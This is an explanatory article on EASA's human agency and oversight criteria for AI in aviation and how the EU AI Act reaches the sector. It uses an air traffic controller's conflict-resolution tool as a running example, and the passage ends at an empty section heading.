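# Human agency criteria for AI in safety-critical aviation

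## What does it mean to check that AI supports human decisions?

Human agency criteria are tests of whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system leaves a person, usually a pilot or an air traffic controller in aviation, able to form a decision and carry it out. Both the organisation that wants to put the system into service and the regulator that has to approve it apply these tests. The fullest set comes from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024). Machine learning software gets its behaviour from training on data instead of from rules written by a programmer. EASA defines human agency in the paper as the capacity "to make choices and to impose those choices on the world".

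Suppose an air traffic controller sees two airliners on her radar screen at the same altitude, flying towards each other. An AI tool proposes turning the eastbound aircraft twenty degrees to the right. The controller can accept, change or ignore the proposal, and neither aircraft turns until she gives the instruction.

Suppose each aircraft flies at 450 knots, closing the gap by 15 nautical miles a minute, and the controller must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart. If the proposal appears when they are 40 miles apart, she has 2 minutes and 20 seconds before they break that limit. She has somewhat less time to act, because the pilot must hear the instruction and the aircraft needs time to turn.

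### Three meanings of "the human decides"

Most people would say the controller decides here, which could mean that she has formal authority. EASA defines authority as the ability to make decisions without needing approval from another member of the operation. The controller has it if the rules and the software let her refuse the turn, and if no turn happens without her. An inspector can establish this from the procedures and the screen design, without watching a controller at work.

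They could also mean that she has the effective ability to decide. For that, she needs time to think, information about the traffic, enough skill to judge the proposal, and at least one other course of action that would still work. The last condition follows from EASA's description of decision-making as selecting a course of action from among several possible options.

Or they could mean felt agency, the controller's own sense that she brought the outcome about.

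A controller can keep formal authority over a decision after losing the effective ability to make it. Suppose the tool shows its proposal late, when the aircraft are 15 miles apart and 40 seconds remain. The controller is handling eleven other flights. The screen gives the new heading but no predicted paths, so she cannot tell whether the turn would send the aircraft towards a third one. She has let the tool solve such conflicts for a year, and working one out by hand now takes her longer than it used to. Two minutes earlier she could have had either aircraft climb, but there may no longer be room. The turn still requires her approval, so she has the same authority as in the easy version of the case, but all she can do is approve it or let the conflict continue.

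A check for the button alone would pass both versions. EASA (2026) made much the same point in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, writing that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggested that regulators ask applicants, among other questions, whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. That question is about effective ability, and nobody can answer it from the screen design alone.

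Felt agency may not match either of the other two. After the late proposal, the controller may well think that she resolved the conflict, because she pressed the button and gave the instruction herself. A controller who has ample time, checks every proposal and agrees with forty of them in a shift may come to feel that the tool is running her sector, although she could overrule it at any moment. Controllers' reports that they feel in charge are therefore weak evidence that they are. Psychologists study this feeling in separate experiments, and it matters for other reasons, such as its effect on how far people accept responsibility for a result.

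### Four functions a machine can take over

So far the case has treated the turn as a single decision, but other work comes before and after it, and a machine can do any part of that work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided what automation can do into four classes of function. Information acquisition senses and registers data, which here are the radar positions, altitudes and flight plans. Information analysis draws inferences from the data, such as where each aircraft will be in two minutes and how close the pair will come. Decision selection picks one action from the alternatives, such as a right turn over a left turn or a climb. Action implementation carries out the choice, here by sending the instruction to the pilot.

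Each of the four functions can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic, and one system can automate them to different degrees. The tool in the case gathers and analyses the information almost by itself, proposes a decision and leaves the controller to carry it out. A different product might only highlight the converging pair. Another might send the turn to the aircraft unless the controller objected within ten seconds. Calling all three "AI support for controllers" hides the most important difference between them, which is how much they leave the controller to decide and do. For this reason, EASA uses the four functions to sort AI systems into levels.

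The division also shows that a tool can damage a decision without making it. If the software drops the third aircraft from its analysis, the controller still chooses freely, but from a flawed set of options. She has full authority and may have plenty of time, but she lacks information and has no obvious way of noticing that it is missing.

One reason to automate the analysis is that people are not very good at it. In *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), the US National Research Council listed extrapolating complex four-dimensional trajectories (three dimensions of space, and time) among controllers' vulnerabilities, along with heavy use of working memory. Controllers can be very effective at solving problems when they have accurate information that stays in view. This seems to favour a tool that predicts the paths and leaves the solution to the person. But the same list of vulnerabilities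 includes monitoring for rare, unexpected events. A tool that is nearly always right replaces one task that people do badly with another, because the controller supervising it must catch the rare wrong proposal.

Parasuraman and colleagues expected trade-offs of this kind. They argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and can place new coordination demands on the operator. They therefore made its effects on human performance, including workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill, the primary criterion for deciding what to automate and how far. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action were secondary criteria, though an engineer might naturally start with reliability.

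### Where the criteria come from

The European criteria began outside aviation, with the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence that the European Commission set up in June 2018. In 2019 the group produced non-binding ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, based on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. From these it developed seven requirements. The first is "human agency and oversight", and the other six cover technical robustness and safety; privacy and data governance; transparency; diversity and fairness; societal and environmental well-being; and accountability. In 2020 the group turned the requirements into a self-assessment questionnaire, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which is also non-binding.

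ALTAI was meant for all kinds of AI, and its introduction to human agency gives recommender systems, predictive policing and financial risk analysis as examples. EASA reworded some of the questions for aviation and linked most of those on human agency and oversight to its own objectives. ALTAI's questions concern "subjects", meaning anyone a system affects, but EASA's version concentrates on the staff who use or maintain the system, because EASA reasons that their safety in turn ensures the safety of the public. The criteria therefore cover passengers' safety but hardly address the decisions passengers make.

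According to EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), an internal task force began work on the adaptation in October 2018 and published a first roadmap in February 2020. A first concept paper followed in December 2021, for systems that only assist a person. The 2023 roadmap extended the plan beyond machine learning to other techniques, including systems that reason from stored knowledge, and to decisions shared by people and machines. The March 2024 concept paper covers both assistance and shared decisions, which EASA calls human-AI teaming. In June 2026, EASA (2026) opened a proposed third issue of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. It adds advanced automation, where the person may be at a remote site or absent.

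EASA arranges its guidance in four "building blocks":

- Trustworthiness analysis establishes what the system is for and who will use it, and assesses its safety, its security and, with the help of ALTAI, its ethics.
- AI assurance gathers the evidence that developers have trained and tested the system properly, and provides for recording its behaviour in service.
- Human factors for AI deals with what the person using the system needs, such as timely explanations, a workable division of tasks and ways to catch errors.
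- Safety risk mitigation addresses the risk that remains when developers cannot look far enough inside a model to satisfy the AI assurance and human factors objectives in full.

Every application needs the full trustworthiness analysis. The depth of the rest of the assessment depends on how critical the system is and how much of the decision-making it does.

In the 2020 roadmap, the human factors block covered only explainability, the capability to tell people how a system reached its result. EASA found this too narrow when it began writing objectives for systems that act alongside a person. Evidence about the model does not show what a person can do with its output. In the controller's case, for example, developers could show that the proposed turn is correct in every test they run and attach a clear explanation to it, but the proposal would still come late, leaving the controller 40 seconds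 to respond while handling eleven other flights.

### How aviation approves a system

Aviation regulators apply human agency criteria through the ordinary approval process. The applicant is the organisation that asks for approval. For the conflict tool, this could be the manufacturer or the air navigation service provider that employs the controller, depending on which approval they need. The regulator sets objectives, which are numbered statements of what the applicant should show, and the applicant provides the evidence. A means of compliance is a method the regulator is prepared to accept for meeting an objective.

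Under objective CO-05 of the concept paper, the applicant is expected to document how it collects end users' input and takes account of it during development. End users are the people who work with the system in operation, in this case the controllers. The matching means of compliance is to involve end-user representatives in planning, design, testing and approval, and to record their involvement. EASA calls its means of compliance "anticipated" because the concept paper is preparation for formal rules and does not set them. EASA can still refer to this material in a particular certification project.

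Safety assessors start from the principle that the worse the effect of a failure, the less likely it must be, so they require more evidence where a failure could do more harm. They can estimate a failure rate for hardware, but software does not wear out, and they do not normally assign it a probability of failing. Instead, they examine how carefully the developer specified, built and checked it. The assurance level sets how much rigour they require. The strictest level is A for items on board an aircraft and 1 for air traffic management software.

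Machine learning is hard to fit into this arrangement because part of the behaviour comes from data and no written requirement describes it completely. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA therefore said it would at first accept no component trained on labelled examples at levels A or B on board, or at levels 1 or 2 in air traffic management software. For models that find patterns in unlabelled data, it would accept only level D on board or level 4 in air traffic management software. If the safety assessment put the learned part of the conflict tool at level 2, the applicant could not get it approved under these limits, however well controllers worked with it.

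European air traffic law suits human agency criteria rather well because it includes the controller in what the authority examines. When a service provider changes how it works, the authority approves the change to the whole "functional system", which the law defines as a combination of procedures, human resources and equipment. If a provider introduced an AI tool and then cut the number of controllers on shift, leaving everyone less time per conflict, the cut would be a second change to the functional system, even if the software stayed the same.

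### Reliance and over-reliance

A controller who reworked every proposal from scratch would gain nothing from the tool, so the criteria have to separate acceptable dependence from dangerous dependence. EASA's guidance distinguishes reliance from over-reliance by whether the end user can still oversee the system. It defines reliance as choosing to depend on or trust the system while keeping that ability, and over-reliance as excessive dependence or trust.

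Acceptance rates are easy to log, but alone they are weak evidence of whether a controller relies on an AI tool properly. A controller who accepts 98 out of 100 proposals may be relying on it properly if 98 were sound and she was in a position to catch the other two. A colleague who accepts only 80 may be over-relying on it if she rejects proposals out of habit or mood and could not say what is wrong with any of them. EASA notes that operators may under-trust a system as well as over-trust it. A controller who dismisses sound warnings keeps all her authority but loses the tool's safety benefit.

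The definition doesn't settle the case of a controller who has the time, information and skill to check a proposal but has stopped checking because the tool has been right for months. She is still capable of oversight, so by that test she is merely relying on the tool. Yet her trust looks excessive in the ordinary sense, and she will miss the next wrong proposal. Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, can affect people who are fully capable of checking.

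The same difficulty affects the evidence. Under Objective ET-02, the applicant is to ensure that the system "bears no risk" of creating over-reliance, and the anticipated means of compliance is to verify in testing that end users can oversee the system. Such a test can show that a controller is able to catch a bad proposal when she knows someone is watching, but not what she will do after a year of good proposals. Elsewhere in the same paper, EASA treats over-reliance as a risk that may arise in operation, which organisations should prevent through training and monitor once the system is in service. That is hard to reconcile with "no risk", but it is probably the more realistic demand.

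## Which questions does the check ask, and what counts as an answer?

ET-02 is one of eight objectives in what EASA calls the ethics-based assessment. Under ET-01, the applicant should perform this assessment for any system that uses machine learning. EASA suggests organising it around ALTAI's seven requirements, which it calls "gears". Three other objectives also bear on human agency. ET-05 covers telling people that they are working with AI, ET-07 the new skills they need, and ET-08 the old skills they may lose. The rest deal with personal data, unfair bias and the environment.

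The questions come from *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*, published in 2020 by the European Commission's expert group, AI HLEG. The group said that designers, lawyers, managers and the staff who would work with the system should go through the list together, after a separate assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights. They could skip questions or add their own. Nobody outside the organisation had to see the answers. The group did not guarantee that a system assessed this way would be trustworthy.

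EASA kept the questions, with some rewording, but changed what counts as an answer. It labelled the questions on human agency and oversight G1.a to G1.k, and beside each one it listed the objectives that address it and gave a reason. An applicant who meets those objectives has answered the question, so the answer is usually a training course, a safety analysis or a test that the applicant had to produce anyway.

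The table below gives the questions in shortened form. The codes show which part of EASA's guidance an objective comes from: ORG for organisations, EXP for explainability, SA for safety assessment, IS for information security, DA for the planning and requirements of the learned component, and ET for ethics.

| Item | Question | Where EASA finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| G1.a | Does the system interact with end users, guide them or decide for them, and do they know which outputs are machine-made? | Training and licensing (ORG-08); explanations (EXP-10 to EXP-16) |
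| G1.b | Could end users be unsure whether they are dealing with a person or an AI system? | Training and licensing (ORG-08) |
| G1.c | Could end users come to over-rely on it? | Training (ORG-08); monitoring in service |
| G1.d | Could it interfere with their decisions in some other unintended way? | Company procedures (ORG-01); explanations (EXP-10 to EXP-16) |
| G1.e | Does it simulate social interaction? | No objective |
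| G1.f | Could it create attachment, encourage addiction or manipulate behaviour? | ET-02 |
| G1.g | Is a human in the loop, on the loop or in command? | No objective |
| G1.h | Have the people overseeing it had specific training? | Training and licensing (ORG-08) |
| G1.i | Can the organisation detect and respond to adverse effects on end users? | Safety and security assessment (SA-01 to SA-03, IS-01); monitoring of operating limits (EXP-05, EXP-06, EXP-18, EXP-19); development requirements (DA-01, DA-02, DA-06, DA-07) |
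| G1.j | Can the end user safely override it? | Safety and security assessment (SA-01 to SA-03, IS-01); explanations (EXP-12); development requirements (DA-01, DA-02, DA-06, DA-07) |
| G1.k | Are there special controls for self-learning or autonomous systems? | No objective |

Of the eleven questions, only G1.f leads to an objective written for the ethics-based assessment. Seven lead to objectives elsewhere in the guidance, and three lead to none. ORG-08, which covers training and licensing, appears in four of the answers.

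### The questions on agency

The answer to G1.a determines whether the rest of the list matters. ALTAI's version concerned systems that "interact, guide or take decisions by human end-users", which left it unclear who was deciding. EASA changed "by" to "for", so the question now includes a system that decides in the end user's place. The developer of the conflict tool would answer yes because the tool guides the controller, and almost any other applicant would also answer yes. EASA notes that the answer to a similar question on safety is yes for every system its guidance covers.

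The follow-up questions under G1.a are more useful. They concern confusion over which outputs come from an algorithm. Suppose the controller's screen shows a predicted path from conventional software, a heading from the learned model and a note typed by a colleague in the next sector. If all three look alike, she may trust the model's heading as much as she would a colleague who has just spoken to the pilot. EASA expects on-screen explanations and training to prevent this.

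EASA removed "subjects", which it takes to mean the general public, but in ALTAI the word covers the pilot who receives the turn. Here the pilot is neither a member of the public nor an end user of the controller's tool, so EASA's version of G1.a doesn't require anyone to tell the pilot that software worked out the heading. This usually makes no difference, since the pilot would fly the same turn. But a pilot who doubts an instruction might well want to know whether the controller worked it out or only accepted it from the software.

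G1.b is about confusing an AI system with a person. Nobody would mistake the conflict tool for a colleague, but a synthetic voice on the line from the next sector could cause confusion. EASA again relies on training. ET-05, which EASA files under societal well-being, is nearly the same requirement. Applicants should make end users aware that they are interacting with an AI-based system, and tell them if it records personal data about them. A sentence in the user manual is enough. The controller would learn from it that her equipment contains AI, but not which of the numbers in front of her came from the AI, so meeting ET-05 does not settle the follow-up questions under G1.a.

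For G1.c, EASA relies on training and monitoring to deal with over-reliance. The table lists ORG-06, but the explanation beside it cites ORG-04. More importantly, neither measure requires anything of the designer, who can do a good deal about over-reliance. Training leaves the design unchanged and makes the controller responsible for not over-relying on the tool. The tool could instead wait for the controller to mark her own solution before showing its proposal, or it could show two workable turns and let her compare them.

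G1.d covers any other unintended interference with a person's decision. For the conflict tool, this might be a proposal that interrupts the controller while she is dealing with another pair of aircraft, or a heading already filled in so that accepting it takes one click and changing it takes four. EASA's answer is company procedures, plus explanations precise enough for an "appropriate and correct decision". Explanations help when the controller lacks information, but they do little about interruptions and take time to read. G1.d is also about the person's autonomy, while EASA's wording is about the quality of the decision, so a controller whom the screen steered into the correct turn would satisfy it.

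EASA has no objective for simulated social interaction (G1.e). It defines social interaction as occurring between two people and considers its guidance on human-AI collaboration sufficient. That position was reasonable for a tool that displays headings, but less so for one that holds a conversation.

G1.f concerns emotional attachment, addiction and manipulation. AI HLEG assumed that a system might carry these risks and asked what the organisation had done to reduce them or deal with the consequences. EASA turned the question into a prohibition because it considers systems with the potential for such effects unacceptable in aviation "in the current state of technology". It also added over-reliance to the prohibition, although ALTAI covers it in a separate question. As a result, the guidance contains two conflicting requirements on over-reliance.

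### The questions on oversight

AI HLEG offered three descriptions of human oversight, and organisations could tick as many as applied. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle. A human on the loop can intervene during the design cycle and monitor the system in operation. A human in command can oversee the system's overall activity, including its social and legal effects, and decide whether and when to use it.

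EASA does not use these categories, explaining only that they aren't needed in the rest of its paper and that an applicant who wants to use them should define them. A better reason to avoid them is that "in the loop" doesn't distinguish the good version of the tool from the bad one. The controller in the original case is in the loop because she can intervene in every decision, but she is also in the loop when the proposal arrives with 40 seconds left and she can only approve it. Another reason is that "on the loop" is hard to apply. If the tool sent the turn unless she objected within ten seconds, most engineers would say she was on the loop, but ALTAI's definition requires taking part in the design cycle, which a controller on shift does not do.

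Dropping "in command" removes the question of who may decide to work without the tool, temporarily or permanently. In a control room, the supervisor or the service provider may make that decision, and the controller may have no say. EASA's remaining questions on oversight concern individual operations and the training of the people who oversee them.

G1.h covers that training, which EASA addresses through licensing. This is probably the best match in the list, since aviation already licenses controllers and pilots and examines them on the equipment they use.

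G1.i fits less well. It concerns ways of detecting and responding to adverse effects on the end user. EASA answers with the safety and security assessments, and with monitoring of whether the system stays inside its operational boundaries, the conditions for which its developers designed it. These measures check the system itself. The monitoring should detect when the conflict tool meets denser traffic than its training data contained. But it would find nothing wrong if the tool worked within its limits while its proposals kept breaking the controller's concentration, even though that is an adverse effect on the end user.

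EASA's best edit was to G1.j. ALTAI's version called for a "stop button" or a procedure to abort an operation safely. EASA objected that a stop button is a particular design choice that may not suit every system, and instead called for a procedure that lets a human end user safely override the operation. Suppose a more automated version of the conflict tool tells one aircraft to turn right and another to descend, and the controller presses stop after the first has begun to turn but before the second has begun to descend. The software halts, but the two aircraft are left in a half-finished manoeuvre that nobody planned. To override the operation safely, the controller needs to be able to substitute a workable plan of her own.

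EASA sets no objective for G1.k, on self-learning and autonomous systems, because it thinks the question mixes two unrelated things. This is fair, because a system can learn by itself without having any power to act, and one that follows fixed rules can act alone. The rest of the explanation is confusing because EASA takes "self-learning" to mean unsupervised learning, the search for patterns in unlabelled data, and writes that the paper does not cover it, but the main text gives guidance on it, including the use of separate data sets for training, validation and testing. The entry is probably left over from an earlier issue. EASA promised guidance on autonomous systems in a later revision.

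### New skills and old ones

ALTAI's questions about work and skills fall under societal well-being, and EASA regards most of them as a matter for other authorities. EASA kept two concerns because they affect safety.

Under ET-07, the applicant identifies the skills that users and end users will need by comparing past working practice with what the new system requires of them. For example, a controller who used to find a workable turn herself now has to judge the turn the conflict tool proposes, recognise traffic the tool was not built for, and take over when necessary. EASA expects theoretical and practical training in the new skills, followed by mentoring on the job.

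ET-08 covers skills that people may stop practising. The applicant assesses the risk of de-skilling, analyses what training would counter it, and provides that training, for example in a simulator or other controlled environment. The effort should rise with the AI level. For example, EASA calls for stricter measures at Level 2B, where the person and the system collaborate on a shared goal, than at Level 2A, where the system helps the person towards their own goal.

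The weak point of ET-08 is that it tests skills too early. EASA wants an evaluation at the end of the training programme to confirm that skills remain at "an adequate proficiency level". But a controller who lets the tool solve conflicts loses the habit of solving them by hand over months of live work, after the evaluation. Regular practice would address this. EASA's wording allows it but sets neither an interval nor a minimum standard, so an applicant could meet ET-08 with a demanding simulator session every three months or with a single course.

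People in the industry want a regulator to oversee de-skilling. Berlenga (2025), in *Ethics for AI in Aviation*, presented an EASA survey in which aviation professionals judged eight hypothetical cases, one of them about de-skilling. According to Waller, EASA's representative in Southeast Asia, in the slide presentation *The ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, 89% of respondents thought de-skilling needed regulation. Some 76% wanted EASA to oversee it, the highest share among the six topics for which he gives a figure. The survey had only 231 respondents, and about a fifth of them worked for national aviation authorities and might be expected to favour regulation. Even if all of that fifth thought de-skilling needed regulation, more than 85% of the other respondents must have agreed. The survey is good evidence that people who work in aviation worry about de-skilling, but it can't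 show how much skill they lose.

### What "no risk" could mean

ET-02 allows "no risk" of over-reliance, whereas aviation safety normally works with levels of risk that people have agreed to tolerate. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* similarly defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm, on the assumption that complex technologies are rarely safe in an absolute sense. EASA follows the normal practice elsewhere in the same chapter. Just before the ethics-based assessment, it tells applicants to reduce the risk of cyberattacks to an acceptable level, and in ET-08 it tells them to assess and mitigate the risk of de-skilling.

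No test could establish that no controller will miss a wrong proposal. Suppose sixty controllers each work a simulator session containing a few wrong proposals, and all sixty catch every one. If 5% of controllers were prone to miss them, this result would still occur in about one in twenty-two trials. So even if controllers behaved in the simulator as they do at work, the developer could only just rule out a rate above 5%, and could not rule out lower rates.

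A literal reading of ET-02 would also count a tool's reliability against it, because people are more likely to rely too much on a tool that has been right for months than on one that is wrong half the time. EASA surely doesn't intend this. But if "no risk" means that training and monitoring keep the risk low, ET-02 adds little to the answer already given for G1.c, apart from the test of whether end users can perform oversight.

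A flat prohibition makes more sense for attachment and addiction. A developer can leave out the features that produce them, such as praise for accepting proposals, a running score or an invented personality, and an inspector can check that they are absent. A controller loses nothing without these features, but she would lose a great deal if the developer made the tool less accurate to keep her from trusting it. "No risk" is strict but workable if it is read as a ban on certain features.

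Manipulation is harder to identify. Suppose an airline-funded version of the conflict tool favours turns that save fuel and shows them in green, with the alternatives in grey. One inspector might call this manipulation, and another a sensible display of the preferred option. EASA acknowledges that ET-02 needed precise definitions of reliance, over-reliance and attachment, but mentions none for manipulation, and relies on the system's explanations to address part of the problem. An explanation that disclosed the preference for saving fuel would help if the controller had time to read it.

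### Whether a cross-reference is an answer

The case for EASA's method is that it makes specific people responsible for a vague question and defines what they must produce. A company using ALTAI could write "yes" next to the question about the override and move on. Under EASA's scheme, safety engineers have to examine what happens if the override fails or if someone uses it at the wrong time, and security specialists have to consider whether an attacker could block or trigger it. The developers must write the override down as a requirement, and suitable experts must review that requirement before anyone builds the software. If the override doesn't work, the regulator can point to the objective that the applicant failed to meet. An ethics committee with a general duty to protect human autonomy would find it much harder to stop a project.

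The method also avoids a parallel assessment by people who may know little about air traffic control. ALTAI is so general that most of its questions need translating before an engineer can use them.

Except under ET-02, a system that meets the technical objectives automatically passes the questions on agency and oversight, because EASA counts meeting those objectives as the answer. The assessment therefore doesn't independently check whether the objectives were the right ones. This doesn't matter when the objectives match the question well, as with training for oversight. But when the match is poor, as with adverse effects on end users, an applicant can complete every linked task without addressing the original concern.

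In the earlier case of the late proposal, the controller is trained, knows that the proposal comes from an AI system and has a clear explanation of it on the screen. On a quick reading, the applicant can therefore answer every item acceptably. But none of the eleven questions covers how much time the end user has or whether she has another workable option. Only G1.j comes close, and only if the assessor gives full weight to "safely". With 40 seconds left and perhaps no room to climb, the controller can reject the turn but may have nothing safe to replace it with. An assessor who checks only that the override function works will pass the tool, but one who also asks what the controller would do after using the override should fail the tool, or at least send it back for earlier warnings.

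Relying so heavily on training under ORG-08 also places the burden on the person whose agency the criteria are supposed to protect. Training is familiar, easy to document and often cheaper than redesign, but a course on over-reliance will not give the controller more time if the tool presents its proposals too late.

### Revisions since 2024

EASA seems to have noticed the problem with ET-02. In the wording that Waller presented for its rulemaking in November 2025, the "no risk" demand still covers attachment, addictive behaviour and manipulation, but no longer over-reliance. In another presentation from the same day, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, Waller notes that EASA had "pushed" over-reliance to the human factors part of the guidance. The duty to tell people that they are interacting with AI appears to move to explainability. By September 2026, EASA was describing the ethics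 theme in terms of fairness, non-discrimination and public confidence, and placing training, override and a workable human role under human oversight and human factors.

This is an improvement because human factors specialists already study how displays, workload and timing affect reliance, and they can specify design changes as well as training courses. It also removes a standard for over-reliance that nobody could meet.

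The new wording also has a gap. It applies the ban on attachment, addiction and manipulation to Level 2 systems, which can take decisions or actions automatically under human oversight, so it misses the conflict tool, a Level 1 system that only proposes a turn. Yet a system that gives advice can manipulate a person at least as easily as one that acts for itself, since advice works only by influencing what the person does. Waller's slides also add a requirement that Level 2 systems and their concept of operations have no "socially unacceptable characteristics". Without a definition or a test, this is the kind of vague ethical requirement that EASA's method was good at avoiding.

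Berlenga wrote that EASA would strengthen the ethics-based assessment in the third issue of the concept paper, partly because two thirds of the professionals in the survey rejected at least one of the eight cases. According to EASA (2026), the proposed issue extends the guidance to more AI techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on the issue's opening chapters, reports that every applicant must still carry out the ethics assessment, however minor the system, and that the guidance now covers large language models. These models can generate chat, sympathy and flattery, so EASA will find it harder to argue that simulated social interaction needs no guidance of its own.

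The essay also describes two forms of oversight for advanced automation, the group of systems that EASA had set aside when it left G1.k unanswered. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system raises an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent technical system emulates a human overseer. Remote oversight has the same problem as the late proposal, because the person may receive the alert with little time left and no picture of the traffic. When EASA rewrote the question about the stop button, it added that the override should be "by a human end-user", but delegated oversight leaves no such person in the operation.

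## Which of these criteria does the law require?

The eleven questions on agency and oversight are guidance, and European law does not yet require anyone to answer them before putting an AI system into service in aviation. EASA has proposed turning part of that guidance into specifications but had not finished as of September 2026. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (AI Act) contains a binding article on human oversight, but that article applies to aircraft and air traffic equipment only through aviation rules.

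| Text | Legal force | What it covers on human agency |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Binding on makers of most high-risk AI systems, but only indirect in aviation | Whether overseers can understand, doubt, disregard and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 108 | Binding on the European Commission when it writes certain aviation rules | An instruction to take Article 14 into account |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Proposal | Human factors and ethics specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems |
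| EASA's concept paper, Issue 2 | Guidance | The eleven questions and the objectives linked to them |

### What Article 14 demands

Apart from a few bans, the AI Act is strictest about "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives robot-assisted surgery and software that sorts job applications as examples. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), overseers should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and stay aware of automation bias. They should also be able to decide when not to use the output, override it, and interrupt the system.

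For the conflict tool, this means the controller would have to know, for example, that its predictions get worse near thunderstorms. She would also have to know that people tend to accept such a tool's proposals too readily, and she would need a way to reject a proposed turn or switch the tool off.

Unlike EASA's list, Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to decide, in a particular situation, not to use the system at all. EASA dropped the question about this when it left out ALTAI's human-in-command category. If the aviation rules follow Article 14 closely, they should restore it.

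Article 14 requires rather little on automation bias. The maker has to enable overseers to remain aware of this tendency, and Waller lists the passage among the starting points for EASA's work on ethics. But a controller who knows about automation bias may still accept a wrong proposal. A maker could arguably comply by putting a warning in the manual, without changing how the tool presents its proposals.

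Article 14 also includes the stop button that EASA removed from its own list, but it allows a similar procedure instead and requires the system to halt in a safe state. This does not address a half-finished manoeuvre, where halting could leave the two aircraft in danger even though the software is in a safe state.

Article 14 does not mention time or workable alternatives. A lawyer could argue that a controller with 40 seconds left cannot "effectively" oversee the tool. The maker could reply that the controller understands the tool, can reject its proposal and can switch it off, which are the abilities the article lists. The law therefore leaves the same gap as EASA's questions, and a regulator would have to fill it by interpreting the word "effectively".

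Human oversight under the Act is meant particularly for risks that remain after the developer has met the other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness. A developer therefore shouldn't offer the controller's vigilance as a substitute for a reliable model.

### Why it reaches aviation indirectly

Aviation authorities already approve equipment before it enters service, and the AI Act avoids adding a second approval process. Article 2(2) exempts high-risk products covered by certain existing sector laws from nearly all of the Act, including Article 14. One of these laws is Regulation 2018/1139, the basic regulation on aviation safety, but the 2024 text lists it only as far as it concerns drones and their equipment.

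The conflict tool is therefore not on that list, nor is it on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. The Commission's overview mentions transport as an example of critical infrastructure, but the entry in the 2024 Act lists road traffic but not air traffic.

Article 108 links the AI Act to aviation law by amending the basic regulation. When the Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in airworthiness, air traffic management or drones, it must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account. These requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, include risk management, data governance, human oversight and cybersecurity. 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on a drone-regulation blog, lists each article.

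Taking a requirement into account is a weaker duty than applying it. The Commission could probably replace the stop button with a safe override, as EASA did in its guidance, and explain why, but it could hardly adopt rules that ignored override altogether. It has considerable freedom between those two options. Article 14 by itself places no obligation on applicants.

The instruction in Article 108 also stops at Article 15, so it does not oblige the Commission to consider Article 26, which is in a different section of the Act. Article 26 requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Aviation licensing already covers competence and training. Support is less certain, for example when the controller is handling eleven other flights as the proposal appears.

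An airline's rostering software could come under Article 14 directly, although the conflict tool does not. The Act treats AI that allocates work according to people's behaviour or personal traits as high-risk, and Article 2(2) does not exempt it. The law could therefore require human oversight of the software that schedules crews before it requires the same for the AI in their cockpit.

### The 2026 amendments

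The EU changed the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, on 16 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the final law, Regulation 2026/1744, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives 27 July as the date it entered into force.

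The new law postpones parts of the Act so that the necessary standards can be ready. The 2024 text would have applied the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to listed uses such as rostering, and from August 2027 to AI in regulated products. The Commission originally proposed latest dates of 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

These dates matter for the rostering software but much less for the conflict tool. Article 108 is an instruction to the Commission, so an aviation applicant's duties begin when the aviation rules take effect. The Omnibus also amends the basic aviation regulation, but the indirect route remains. In September 2026, after the changes came into force, EASA still described Article 108 as the link between the AI Act and aviation law.

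The Omnibus moved machinery onto a similar route. Two European trade union officials, Ståhl and Romani (2026), criticise this change in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so it does not brake, and no record shows why. The Commission has until August 2028 to write AI safeguards into the machinery rules. Manufacturers can follow technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee.

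The same objection applies to aviation, where the sector rules on AI are also unfinished. The gap is less dangerous there because the authorities can refuse approval or set extra conditions for a particular design. But without a specific rule on human agency, an authority has to decide for itself what to require, and applicants with similar tools could face different requirements.

### EASA's rulemaking task

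EASA is preparing the aviation rules under rulemaking task RMT.0742. In the terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, EASA bases the work on Issue 2 of the concept paper and divides it into four subtasks:

- a general framework for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the AI Act
- acceptable means of compliance and guidance to go with it
- changes to the rules for the domains that Article 108 names
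- changes for other domains, such as aerodromes

EASA expects to amend 14 numbered regulations and three further regulatory frameworks. The important ones for the conflict tool cover air traffic service providers, ground equipment and controllers' licences. Others cover flight operations, aircrew and information security.

The first result is Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, which EASA published on 10 November 2025. Its full title, given in the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), names detailed specifications, acceptable means of compliance and guidance material. EASA can issue all of these itself, but only the Commission can amend the regulations. The general specifications would therefore have limited force until the regulations for each domain refer to them. A second proposal is intended to add those references.

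### What the proposal covers

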